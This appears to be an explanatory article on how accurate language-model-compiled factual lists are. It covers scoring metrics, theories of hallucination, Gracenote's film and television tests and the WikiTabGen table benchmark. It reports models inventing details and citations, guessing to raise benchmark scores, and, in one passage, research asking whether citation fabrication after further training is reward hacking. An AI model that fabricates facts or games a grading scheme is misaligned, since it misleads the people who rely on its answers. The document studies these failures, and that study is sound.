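# How reliable are factual lists compiled by language models, and how to check them

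## What can go wrong in a list, and how the errors are counted

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how texts continue, and can then write new ones. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask them for factual lists, such as a director's films with release years and runtimes, the literature on a drug with authors and dates, or the firms in an industry with their founding years. Such a list is in effect a small table. Each item, such as a film, is an *entry* and forms a row. Each type of fact listed for every entry, such as runtime, is an *attribute* and forms a column. A single value, such as one film's runtime, is a *cell*.

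A model can write the list *closed-book*, using only what it learned in training, or its answer can be *grounded* in documents that someone supplies or that the model looks up. A *search agent* is a model that searches and reads pages in several steps before it answers. With either method, the list tends to look finished, and a cell with no basis has the same format as the cells around it. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a *hallucination*.

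### The faults

A wrong entry in a list may be fabricated, or it may be real but not belong there. Suppose a model lists the thirteen feature films Stanley Kubrick directed. If the list includes *Napoleon*, with a year and a runtime, that entry is fabricated, because Kubrick planned the film for years but never shot it. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* would be a real entry that doesn't belong, because Kubrick developed the film but Steven Spielberg directed it. Searching for the finished film would catch *Napoleon* but not *A.I.*, which has a page in every film database. To catch *A.I.*, someone has to check that page against the condition for being on the list, which is that Kubrick directed the film.

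A reader can confirm every entry in a list without noticing that one is missing. For example, *Fear and Desire*, Kubrick's first feature, is easy to leave out of a list of his thirteen features. A duplicate can make the omission harder to notice. If the list includes *Dr. Strangelove* twice, once under its short title and once under its full title, it still has thirteen entries.

Other errors occur within rows. *Barry Lyndon* came out in 1975, so a list that gives 1976 has a wrong attribute. A list that dates *Killer's Kiss* to 1956 and *The Killing* to 1955 swaps the two films' years. A swap is harder to catch because both years appear in Kubrick's filmography, so a check that only looks for each value on the source page will pass them. If a whole column shifts down by one row, nearly every cell is wrong even though every value is genuine.

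Some cells are right or wrong only by convention. *The Shining* runs 144 minutes in its American version and 119 in its European one, so a list of running times needs to specify the version. Formatting can also affect whether a cell is marked correct. In *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean-language test of search agents, Jeong (2026) found that a simple comparison would mark a correct "12,742 km" wrong if the stored answer was "12742". Jeong's scoring program therefore strips separators and units, and treats a year alone as matching a full date in that year.

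A list can also contain errors because the model's training data is out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer became false after the Paris games, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. An outdated list of a living director's films would lack an entry whether or not the error is called a hallucination. Newer data helps with this kind of error, but making the model more willing to answer "I don't know" does not.

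### Four scores for one list

To score a model's list, researchers compare it with a *reference list*, which they take as correct and complete. *Precision* (P) is the share of the model's items that are correct, and *recall* (R) is the share of the reference list that the model included. If a model was asked for certain films and listed every film ever made, it would have perfect recall and almost no precision, yet the plain average of the two would be about one half. Researchers therefore usually combine them with the harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two.

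F1 gives different results depending on what one counts. The *membership score* is F1 over entries, ignoring their attributes. The *cell score* is F1 over individual cells. The *row score* is F1 over rows, and a row counts as correct only if the entry and all its attributes are right. *Table success* is the share of tables with no missing, extra or wrong cells, so a single table either passes or fails.

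Suppose the true list has 20 films, each with a title, a year and a runtime, which makes 60 cells. The model also returns 20 films, but only 18 of them are on the true list. One of those 18 has a wrong year, and three others have a wrong runtime.

| Score | What is right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Membership score | 18 of 20 films | 0.90 |
| Cell score | 50 of 60 cells | 0.83 |
| Row score | 14 of 20 rows | 0.70 |
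| Table success | the table has errors | 0 |

The two films that do not belong account for six of the ten wrong cells, and the wrong year and runtimes account for the other four. Precision and recall are equal here only because both lists have 20 films. If the model had listed only the 18 films that belong, precision would be 1, recall 0.90 and the membership score 0.95. The row score also depends on where the errors fall. If the wrong year had been in the same row as a wrong runtime, 50 cells would still be right, but 15 rows would be right instead of 14.

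Published figures should be read with care, because papers name the scores inconsistently. Jeong uses "Item-F1" for the membership score, while WikiTabGen, a test in which models write whole tables from memory, uses "keys F1". But *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test in which agents fill tables from the web, uses "item-level F1" for single cells. In *DeepWideSearch* (2025), a later test on the same pattern, "Column-F1" measures whether the agent found the right entries, but in Jeong's work it measures attribute cells, and only in rows whose entry matches the reference. By Jeong's rule, the film list would score 32 of 36, or 0.89, because the two missing films and the two wrong ones are not counted.

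### How small error rates add up

With two attributes for each of the 20 films, the list has 40 cells to fill. If each cell has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, so more than half of such lists would contain a mistake. At 200 cells, the chance of a table with no errors is below 2%. The English-language tables of Wong and colleagues average about 939 cells, and a model would need to get 99.93% of cells right to have an even chance of producing a perfect table of that size.

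The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because many cells in a list can come from one source. A model that takes its runtimes from a database of television cuts will get many of them wrong, and a model that finds one good page may get a whole table right. Without any assumption about how errors are correlated, 98% accuracy per cell is compatible with anything from 20% to 98% of the 40-cell lists being free of errors. The figure is 20% if no list has more than one error, and 98% if every list with an error is wrong in all 40 cells.

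Jeong's results suggest that real errors are far from independent. The model GPT-5.5 reached a membership score of 92.8% and a row score of 53.7%. If each row independently had a 53.7% chance of being right, even the shortest tables in that test, which have eight rows, would be perfect less than 1% of the time, and longer ones almost never. In fact 19.3% of the tables were perfect. Part of the reason must be that some tables are easier than others. But a single mistake can also spoil several rows. Several of Jeong's tables ask for every combination of two things, such as each province in each of two elections, so an agent that overlooks one province loses two rows. The true figure for a given model could be well above or below 45%, so that number is best read as a warning about long lists.

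### Why models err from memory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to the statistics of the initial training on text and partly to the way the field grades its models.

In the initial training, or pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a huge corpus. The resulting *base model* will make errors, they argue, even if the corpus contains none. The proof compares writing with a seemingly easier task, that of judging whether a given statement is valid. Mix true statements from the training distribution half and half with false ones picked at random, and use the model as a judge: it accepts a statement if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/|E|,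 where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly the model is calibrated, that is, how far the probability it gives to the accepted statements departs from their share in the training text. The factor 2 comes from simple bookkeeping. A false statement that the judge accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but at least 1/|E| of what the model writes. So wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart, a calibrated model must write false ones.

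Arbitrary facts are the hardest to tell apart, because no pattern connects a person with a birthday. For these the argument yields a number. It goes back to Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and to an estimator by Alan Turing. If one draws a sample and some items turn up exactly once, the share of such items estimates the chance that the next draw will be something not yet seen. Applied to training data, the share of facts that appear exactly once (the singleton rate, sr) indicates how much the model has never met. The facts seen once need not themselves come out wrong, since a model may well have memorized them. They serve as a gauge for the facts it never saw, on which it can only guess. In the version of 2025, which allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

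error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections are small in that case. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, which takes off half a percentage point, and a billion training examples take off another half. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran simulations in which errors did rise roughly in line with the share of facts seen once.

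This suggests that errors in film lists are more likely in facts that appear on few pages. The release year of a famous film appears beside its title on thousands of pages, while the runtime of a minor documentary may appear on only one. The bound is of little use when all the facts appear often, as with capital cities, which models seldom get wrong. It is also weaker when only a few wrong answers are plausible, as with the release year of a film whose decade is known, because a guess is then sometimes right.

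After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading works against this effort. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy despite giving far fewer wrong answers.

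List scores can also reward guessing. Table success counts an empty cell the same as a wrong one, so filling it with a guess can only help. F1 is only somewhat stricter, because adding a doubtful entry raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The film list has a membership score of 0.90, so adding any title that is more than 45% likely to belong would raise its expected score.

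Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. An updated version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a trial on four leading models of the time. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and declined where its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models as well, so a developer who judges models by accuracy has a reason to leave the safeguard out. When the questions stated the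 scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

The statistical bound concerns base models, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable beyond them. For example, a program that answers from a fixed database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", makes no such errors. However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration does not help avoid these errors if the model still produces statements that were absent from its training data. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fits birthdays better than facts that follow a pattern.

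Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, raise a more serious objection. They assume that the model has perfect data, sees every fact, and may decline to answer. It still makes errors because its memory is limited. A memory that recognizes every true fact but also accepts a share ε of the false ones needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for a share of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%, and the requirement grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Even a small ε does harm, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If a film has one true runtime and a hundred plausible false ones, a share of 1% leaves on average one false runtime that the memory can't distinguish from the true one.

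These errors are a problem for Kalai and colleagues' account because, under the usual training objective, a model that makes the best use of limited memory gives some falsehoods the *same* confidence as facts. No confidence threshold can then remove those falsehoods without removing facts too. Guo and Li tested small models trained on random strings and larger ones fine-tuned on invented identifiers and real book numbers, so it is still unclear how much of the error in commercial chatbots has this cause. The Gemini figures are consistent with it explaining some of the errors but not all. Checking whether two attempts disagreed caught most of the wrong answers, but it also reduced the share of right answers by ten percentage points, and 9% of answers were still wrong.

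Bibliographies pose another problem for the singleton bound. People mention a published work in many places, such as the author's page, catalogues and other papers, so few references should appear only once. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version and suggest that a neural network stores titles poorly compared with a database. That is plausible, and closer to Guo and Li's explanation than to the one based on rare facts.

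Naboulsi (2026) also tested the claim about incentives directly in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comparing base models with further-trained versions of the same models. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but reduced it in the three base models in the original comparison. This is roughly what one would expect if training rewards answers that look well supported. But the results did not support Naboulsi's preregistered prediction that the rise would be steepest where fabricating is most tempting. Since models could produce the same pattern simply by following the request for citations, Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven".

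### What searching changes

A search agent can find facts it did not learn in training. If a page gives the runtime of the minor documentary, the agent can find it and put the page's address beside the cell for someone else to check. In Guo and Li's terms, the limit on memory no longer applies because the facts are stored outside the model, so we should expect fewer invented entries.

Errors still occur when a model can search before answering. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing definite, a guess is still graded better than a blank. Naboulsi cites a study of commercial legal research tools that fabricated 17 to 33% of the time, even though they query a database of court decisions before answering. Such a tool may not retrieve the right decision from the database.

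Searching also introduces errors that a closed-book answer cannot have. Wong and colleagues read through their agents' working steps and found that some searched for only part of what the question asked and others gave up when a search returned little, both of which lead to missing entries. Agents also misread pages that contained the answer, or credited information to the wrong thing, which puts an attribute in another entry's row. Even an agent that copies a page accurately can produce an error if the page is out of date.

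A subtler error occurs when a model's memory conflicts with its source. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model asked where the games took place according to the document answers Paris, which is correct but contradicts the document. In a list, this kind of error produces a correct cell with a link that does not support it, and anyone who opens the link has to work out which to believe.

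The risk of error depends heavily on whether one page contains all the information. In 201 of Jeong's 228 tables, the page that listed the members lacked at least one attribute, so the agent had to look it up for each entry. Film lists are often like this. A director's filmography gives titles and years, but finding the runtimes of 20 films may require 20 more pages, any of which could describe a remake or a different cut.

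## The Gracenote test of film and television facts

Gracenote, a company owned by the audience-research firm Nielsen, sells data about films and television shows to streaming services. Its June 2026 announcement, *Ungrounded LLM fabricates every detail for nearly 1 in 5*, reports a test of how well a language model supplies such data from memory. The test covered 2,600 popular titles in 13 countries, and the attributes included release year and runtime. Gracenote chose the titles, so the model only had to supply their details. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model omits or invents titles when it also has to name them.

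### How the test worked

The advertising trade news site PPC Land (2026) describes the method. In March 2026 Gracenote had Gemini Pro 3.1, a Google model with access to outside data, compile the top 100 films and the top 100 television shows in each country. Gracenote then gave the same instructions to two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. One copy answered closed-book, while the other looked up its answers in Gracenote's database through an MCP server, a program that lets a language model query an outside data source. Gracenote compared the two sets of answers on title, description, actors, genres, release year and, where it applied, runtime.

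The closed-book copy got every measured attribute wrong for 506 titles, or 19.5%. That share ranged from 9.7% in Germany to 28.3% in the Netherlands, and was 21.5% in the United States. For the top 100 American films, 53% of its answers on lead actors matched the database. PPC Land reports that match rates across the 13 countries ranged from 34% (the Netherlands) to 71% (South Korea) for actors, and from 73% (Spain) to 86% (the United Kingdom) for genres. Genres are easier to get right by luck because there are few of them, and a model that confuses one thriller with another still gets the genre right. Neither the announcement nor PPC Land's account gives separate match rates for years or runtimes, the two columns that matter most in a typical film list.

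The errors are heavily concentrated in certain titles. In the United States, 56% of the answers on actors matched. Gracenote's *Can AI find the right TV episode?* (2026), a follow-up from July, puts the average accuracy of the American descriptions at 69%. Genres matched at least 73% of the time in every country. If errors in these three attributes were independent, at most 0.44 × 0.31 × 0.27, or under 4%, of American titles would have all three wrong, and even fewer would have everything wrong. In fact, 21.5% had everything wrong. So the model often got much of a row right when it recognized the title and nothing right when it didn't. A reader who finds a wrong lead actor in a film list has good reason to distrust the rest of that row.

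### The right title with another title's facts

*Heel* is a thriller about a couple who kidnap a 19-year-old criminal. Sonnet 4 gave the right title and year, 2025, but took the description, genre and cast from *Heels*, a drama series that ran on the American channel Starz from 2021 to 2023. It listed Stephen Amell, Alexander Ludwig and Alison Luff instead of the film's stars, Stephen Graham, Andrea Riseborough and Anson Boon.

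*Trucker* is a 2024 horror film directed by Errol Sack, with Katherine Gibson, Dare Taylor and Chuck Cirino. The model again gave the right year, but its description, genre, runtime and cast (Michelle Monaghan, Nathan Fillion and Benjamin Bratt) came from a 2008 drama of the same name.

The correct release years are weaker evidence of the model's memory than they seem. When asked about the animated film *GOAT*, the model replied, according to PPC Land, "I don't have reliable information about a U.S. movie titled 'GOAT' from 2026." That wording suggests that Gracenote's questions included the year, in which case the model only had to repeat it. It is hard to see how else the model could have dated *Heel*, which premiered in Toronto in September 2025 under the title *Good Boy*. Bell (2026), Gracenote's head of product, writes in *Why your LLM thinks “The Madison” is in Wisconsin* that the model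 came out in May 2025. If Gracenote did supply the years, even a high match rate would reveal little about how well the model remembers them.

The change of title may also have contributed to the mix-up. The film press named the three leads in October 2024, seven months before the model came out, so the model may have learned the cast. But it would have learned the cast under the title *Good Boy*, with nothing to connect that film to the later title.

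*Trucker* is a different case, because the 2024 film is older than the model. The model probably gave facts about the 2008 film because people have written much more about that one, which has better-known actors. A model that has seen little or nothing about the newer film can take a plausible answer to every question from the older one. We would expect a model to guess where facts are rare in its training data, but here the guesses are real facts about another film.

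That makes the error awkward to check. Someone who searches for "Trucker" and "Michelle Monaghan" will find plenty of pages confirming that she starred in it, and can confirm the runtime the same way. To find the error, they have to compare the whole row with a page about the 2024 film. Even a title and a year may not identify the right page. There was a second film called *Good Boy* in 2025, a horror film by Ben Leonberg, so a reader needs the director or the cast to tell the two apart.

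Gracenote scored each answer in two ways, by matching its attributes against the database and by assessing its overall factual accuracy. *Heel* received 50% for attributes and 10% for overall accuracy; *Trucker* received 35% and 20%. The attribute score gives credit for a title and year that the question probably contained. In a film list, neither row would be useful, and both would get a row score of zero.

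### Titles newer than the training data

A model's training data ends some time before the model comes out, because developers still have to clean the data, train the model and test it. Businesses then use the model for months or years. PPC Land reports Gracenote's estimate that new material takes at least six months to reach a leading model. Sonnet 4 was ten months old when Gracenote had the list of titles compiled, so its training data could not have included any film or show that first appeared in those ten months, and it also lacked some earlier ones.

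One of the model's two responses to such titles was to say that it had no reliable information. It said this about *GOAT*, which earned nearly $200 million in cinemas, and it also had no information on the thriller *Mercy*, the horror film *Send Help* or the Iranian drama *It Was Just an Accident*. Bell calls this possibly the best response a model can give about a new release. That is surely right for someone compiling a list, because the gaps show which entries to look up.

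In other cases the model described something else. *The Madison*, a drama series with Michelle Pfeiffer about a New York family that moves to Montana, premiered in March 2026. The model described it as a reality show about young adults in Madison, Wisconsin. *GOAT* and *The Madison* were both too new for the model, so newness alone does not determine whether it declines to answer or invents something. One plausible explanation is that some titles suggest an answer more readily than others. *The Madison* is easy to associate with the city, and *Heel* is one letter away from the title of a real series.

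A model's facts can also be outdated, even for titles it recognizes. Gracenote's guide *Hallucinations* (April 2026) gives the example of a show that had three seasons when the model was trained and has five now. The model will probably still answer three. It may also invent an end year for a show that is still running. Film lists are less affected because a film's year and runtime seldom change after release. But if a film was still in production when training ended, the model may have learned an announced date or working title that later changed.

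### Years off by one and runtimes of 90 minutes

The April guide also rates each attribute by how likely a model is to get it wrong and describes the errors to expect. These ratings seem rather different from the results Gracenote published in June and July.

| Attribute | Risk according to Gracenote in April | Error to expect | Agreement with Gracenote's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | low | an actor who often works with the director | 34–71%, by country |
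| Genre | low | missing sub-genres | 73–86%, by country |
| Description | low | mixing up titles of the same name | 69% in the United States |
| Release year | medium | off by one | not given |
| Runtime | medium | a standard length | not given |

Gracenote says its own research has found that models "not infrequently" get a release year wrong by one year, but it doesn't say how often, list the films or name the models. It also says, without mentioning any research, that models tend to give runtimes of 22, 44, 90 or 120 minutes instead of the exact length. Both patterns are plausible, and anyone checking a film list might well look for them.

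In April, Gracenote rated actors as a low risk, below years and runtimes. Two months later, it reported that barely half the answers on lead actors in the top American films matched. The guide does say that models do best with leading names and can mix up titles with the same name, and the June list contained many new titles. Still, if the rating was so far off for an attribute Gracenote later measured, its ratings for the other attributes may be off as well.

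Gracenote attributes off-by-one errors to the way models process numbers in pieces. A model may handle 154 as "15" and "4" and get the second piece wrong. That could produce a wrong last digit in a year, but it does not explain why 1975 would become 1976 more often than 1972 or 1979. If a model has learned the date only approximately, its errors would tend to be close to the right year. Another possibility is that its training data contains both years, because reference works disagree about when a film came out.

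The claim about runtimes would be easy to test by comparing a model's answers with the true runtimes. If 90 minutes made up 20% of the answers but only 5% of the true runtimes, the model would clearly be falling back on a standard length. Frequent answers of 90, 22 or 44 minutes are not enough evidence on their own, because many films last 90 minutes and American television episodes normally run 22 or 44 minutes, with advertising filling the rest of their half-hour or one-hour slots. The 2008 film *Trucker*, for example, runs exactly 90 minutes. Its runtime would have looked like a rounded guess if Gracenote had not traced the other facts in the row to that film.

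### What a release year and a runtime mean

Many films first play at a festival one year and open in cinemas the next. *Heel*, for example, played in Toronto in September 2025 and opened in Britain in March 2026. Gracenote took 2025 as correct. A list of British cinema releases would give 2026, but a model that gave that answer would appear to have made the one-year error that Gracenote describes.

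IMDb and The Movie Database (TMDB), the two databases that film fans use most, have different rules for a film's year. IMDb uses the first public screening. In *Release date of Film is not changing*, a filmmaker, Sharad M, asked IMDb to show the year of general release, and an employee replied that festivals count as an official release. TMDB records each type of release separately. Its guide for volunteer contributors, *Release Dates*, classes a festival screening as a premiere, and the site normally takes a film's year from its first cinema release. *Kumiko, the Treasure Hunter* was therefore a 2014 film on IMDb and a 2015 film on TMDB.

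Dates for the same film can be years apart. IMDb listed one film as *At Sachem Farm* and dated it 1998. TMDB listed it under its American title, *Uncorked*, and dated it 1999, but it did not open in cinemas until May 2001. Some DVDs use the title *Higher Love*. A model could list this film three times, with a different title and year each time, and every row would have some support.

Databases also change their dates. In July 2025, gromit82 (2025), a regular on IMDb's forum, noted in *Independent Feature Film Market* that Whit Stillman's *Metropolitan* had moved from 1990 to 1989 because of a screening at a trade market. IMDb's own rules exclude market screenings open only by private invitation, so the new date was questionable. Another user, robert_selth, found *Heathers* under 1988 on some IMDb pages and under 1989 on others. IMDb's staff then removed the date of a market screening, which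 made *Heathers* a 1989 film on all of them. A model that learned from an older copy of such a page could repeat it exactly and still not match the current version.

Some filmmakers have a financial reason to want a later year. In *Film release is incorrect and impacting distribution options*, a filmmaker named Charles asked IMDb to change 2023 to 2024 because distributors would not consider a film more than a year old. In another forum thread, *Release date* (2026), the maker of a short film objected that IMDb dates it to 2023, when it had a preview screening, while the Academy that awards the Oscars counts a 2024 screening as its first relevant public one. No single year is correct for every purpose in these cases, so a list has to state which kind of release it means. A checker can then use that rule to settle the disputed years.

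Runtimes differ between cuts of a film, as with the two versions of *The Shining*, but the same cut can also have two lengths. Cinemas show most films at 24 frames per second, but European television and video long played them at 25, which shortens a film by about 4%, from 125 minutes to 120, for example. If a model gives 120 minutes for such a film, it may have rounded to a standard length or learned the figure listed for a European DVD. Some American broadcasters also speed up films slightly to fit in more advertising.

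Differences like these could account for some mismatches on year and runtime, but not for the main result of the June test. A festival date would not lead a model to confuse Stephen Amell with Stephen Graham, and a dispute over a film's length does not change its cast or plot. Where every attribute was wrong, the model either described the wrong thing or gave no usable answer.

### How far the results can be trusted

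Gracenote sells the remedy it recommends. In September 2025 it released the MCP server used in the test, and PPC Land describes the study as a case for the company's own product. Bloomberg Law's *Gracenote Accuses OpenAI of Infringing Media Database Copyrights* (2026) reports that Gracenote also sued OpenAI in March, alleging that it trained models on Gracenote's database, which more than 1,000 editors maintain. With that many editors, the database is a reasonable reference for casts and runtimes, but Gracenote had an interest in a striking result and chose the model, the titles and the scoring.

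The more serious problem is that Gracenote used the same database to supply the grounded copy of Sonnet 4 with answers and to grade the closed-book copy. The study therefore measures how often a model without access to the database disagreed with it, not how accurate a model becomes with access. A grounded model could still look up the wrong *Trucker*, and Gracenote's comparison would treat that answer as correct.

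The titles probably made this test harder than most film lists would be. Gracenote tested Sonnet 4, which was released in May 2025, on titles that were popular in March 2026, and some of them were not widely known. *Heel*, for example, took only about $1.2 million at the box office. Sonnet 4 would presumably do much better on Stanley Kubrick's films, which people have been writing about for decades. A newer model would recognize more of the 2025 titles but would have the same difficulty with anything released after its own training.

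It is also unclear how many different titles Gracenote tested. The total of 2,600 is 13 times 200, so a film that was popular in ten countries may count ten times, and one failure to recognize it would then add ten titles to the 506. Some countries' percentages also do not quite fit 200 titles. In Germany, 19 titles make 9.7% only if the total was about 196. A language model compiled the lists, so they may contain mistakes, such as a film with the wrong year or one that was never in a country's top 100.

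Gracenote says that the model "hallucinated" everything about the 506 titles, which would normally mean that it made things up, but the Dutch figures suggest that the count includes titles for which the model gave no answer. If 28.3% of the Dutch titles had every attribute wrong, at most 71.7% of their genres can have been right. Yet no country had a genre match rate below 73%. These figures can both be true if Gracenote left unanswered titles out of the genre rate but counted them among the 506. It is also odd that the model got even the titles wrong, since the question included them, unless it gave no answer. Some of the 506 may therefore be cases like *GOAT*, in which the model responded that it had no information. The model would then be less useful than a database, but it would have made up facts about fewer titles than the headline suggests.

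Other published figures contradict each other. Gracenote's *Why ungrounded large language models can't fix content discovery* (2026) sorts the answers into quality bands, and its figures imply that at most 23% of answers reached the top band in any country, while PPC Land reports 27.5% for the United States. PPC Land's error rates by age of title are also hard to reconcile with its totals for each country. The count of 506 and the match rates for actors are more consistent across the published accounts, but they too are best taken as rough figures for one model on one difficult set of titles.

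They also apply only to a model without search. Bell points out that people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as a chatbot get a model combined with web search and other tools, whereas a streaming service that licenses the model alone has to supply its own data. A chatbot asked for a film list may search the web or answer from the model alone.

### Television episodes

In July, Gracenote repeated the closed-book test with 100 popular television episodes from each of the 13 countries. It gave the model the show's name and the season and episode numbers, and asked for the episode's title, description, actors and genre. This time Gracenote reported missing answers separately. The model had no information on 604 of the 1,300 episodes, or 46.5%, including 31 of the 100 from the United States and 73 of the 100 from Sweden.

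The American episode descriptions were 27% accurate on average, compared with 69% for films and whole shows. The 69 descriptions the model did write averaged about 39% if Gracenote scored the 31 blanks as zero, or 27% if it left them out. Either way, most of what the model wrote was wrong. It often described a different episode of the same show, and for the sixth episode of the second season of *Stranger Things* it combined events from several episodes.

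Episodes are an extreme case of the confusion between *Heel* and *Heels*. Episodes of a series share a title, a style and most of the cast, and often only a number tells them apart. Gracenote concedes that viewers rarely search by number, so the test was harder than an ordinary question about a show. But a table of episodes usually identifies each row by number. The April guide warns that a model may also make up an episode title in the style of the series, such as "The One with the Coffee" for *Friends*, or an air date that falls on the right day of the week. A row with either error would look normal among the genuine ones.

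## Writing whole tables from memory

In both Gracenote tests, the model received a title or an episode number and only had to add the details. Someone who asks for a list usually wants the model to name the entries as well. WikiTabGen tests both and scores the entries separately from their details. Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, ran it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. All four models are long out of date, so the scores don't reflect current performance, but the test still helps show where tables written from memory go wrong.

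### Three ways of asking for a table

The test uses 100 Wikipedia tables. The researchers left out tables with fewer than ten rows, removed columns with gaps or long texts, and wrote a short description of each table by hand. If a table could grow over time, they limited its description to a fixed period, such as George Clooney's films released between 1983 and 2013. The tables have an average of 77.5 rows (median 48) and 6.9 columns. On average, 62% of a table's columns contain numbers or dates.

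Each table has one or more *key columns*, which together identify an entry. In a table of results for the long jumper Susen Tiedtke, the key columns are the year and the competition, and the other columns give the venue and her position. In a film list, the key column would be the title, or the title and the year if two films share a title.

The researchers asked for each table in three ways. The simplest was a single prompt for the full table. In the row-by-row method, they first asked for only the keys, then sent one prompt per key for the rest of its row. In the cell-by-cell method, they also asked for the keys first, but then sent one prompt for each remaining cell. For a table with 77 rows, two key columns and five other columns, the three methods take 1, 78 and 386 prompts.

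The follow-up prompts are worded as if the entry exists. They instruct the model to retrieve the row with a certain key, so if the model invented a competition in the first step, the next prompt asks for its venue. None of the prompts includes an option to leave a cell blank or to answer that there is no such entry.

### What GPT-4 got right

The scoring program pairs a row from the model with a row of the reference table only if all their keys match. It then compares the other cells within each pair, so a row with a wrong key gets no credit for its other cells. Precision and recall count single cells, and the paper's appendix defines them in the usual way. The main text gives both the same denominator, the number of reference cells. This must be a misprint, because precision and recall would then always be equal, and the published values differ.

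GPT-4 did best of the four models. The table gives its F1 scores, averaged over the 100 tables.

| Method | Keys (membership score) | Other cells | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 43.8% | 11.5% | 17.5% |
| Row by row | 53.7% | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| Cell by cell | 53.7% | 11.1% | 18.6% |
| Row by row, with the correct keys supplied | – | 23.9% | 40.0% |

Asking for the keys first made the list more complete but less precise. GPT-4 found 55.8% of the entries this way, compared with 40.6% when it wrote the full table at once, but the share of its entries that were right fell from 62.5% to 55.6%. The extra prompts helped mainly with large tables. On tables of up to about 500 cells, the three methods did about equally well, so on this evidence there is little reason to split up a request for one director's films.

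In the last row of the table, the researchers gave GPT-4 the correct keys and asked only for the other cells. Its score on those cells roughly doubled, from 12.2% to 23.9%. The scoring explains nearly all of this gain, so it is little evidence that the right names helped the model remember the facts. When GPT-4 had to find the keys itself, it could earn credit only in rows whose keys matched. It found 55.8% of the entries and filled in 12.3% of all the other cells correctly, which is about 22% of those cells in the rows it found. This calculation is rough because 55.8% and 12.3% are both averages over tables, but the result is close to 23.9%.

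So GPT-4 was about as accurate per entry in both cases. Even with a complete and correct list of entries, it got about three in four of the remaining cells wrong. The 40.0% for all cells is higher only because it includes the keys that the researchers supplied.

### Right answers that the scoring rejects

The program requires an almost exact match. It ignores capitals, punctuation and spaces, recognizes the same date in different formats, and allows numbers to differ by 0.1%, but otherwise the text has to be identical. Berkovitch and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalize minor differences in format, but argue that small differences matter because most cells contain only a few words or a number.

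The paper's own illustration suggests that the problem could be serious. The model gives "Birmingham" and "3rd" as Tiedtke's venue and position in 1987, while the reference table has "Birmingham, England" and "3". Taken literally, the matching rules would mark both cells wrong. The illustration also shortens the key from "European Junior Championships" to "European Junior", so the whole row would go unmatched. The example may just be simplified, but real answers must have lost points in the same way.

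In another experiment, the researchers added the first row of the reference table to the prompt and left that row out of the scoring. GPT-4's score on the other cells rose from 11.3% to 14.5% when it generated full tables and from 12.5% to 14.8% when it worked row by row. The example row contains no facts about the other entries, but it shows how places and positions are written in the table and what a vague column name means, so at least some of the errors were matters of form or interpretation. One row can't settle every such question, so GPT-4 probably had more of the facts right than the published scores indicate, though how many more is unknown.

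The rules may also be too lenient about years. If the program treated years as ordinary numbers, it would have accepted a release year that was off by one, because 0.1% of 1975 is almost two.

### Size, numbers and popularity

All four models did worse on larger tables, both in finding the entries and in filling in their details. Columns of numbers and dates lowered only the scores for the details, as one would expect if the models were guessing, because a number usually has many plausible wrong values. The models did slightly better than the trend on tables made up entirely of numbers, which Berkovitch and colleagues attribute to keys that are years and therefore easy to list.

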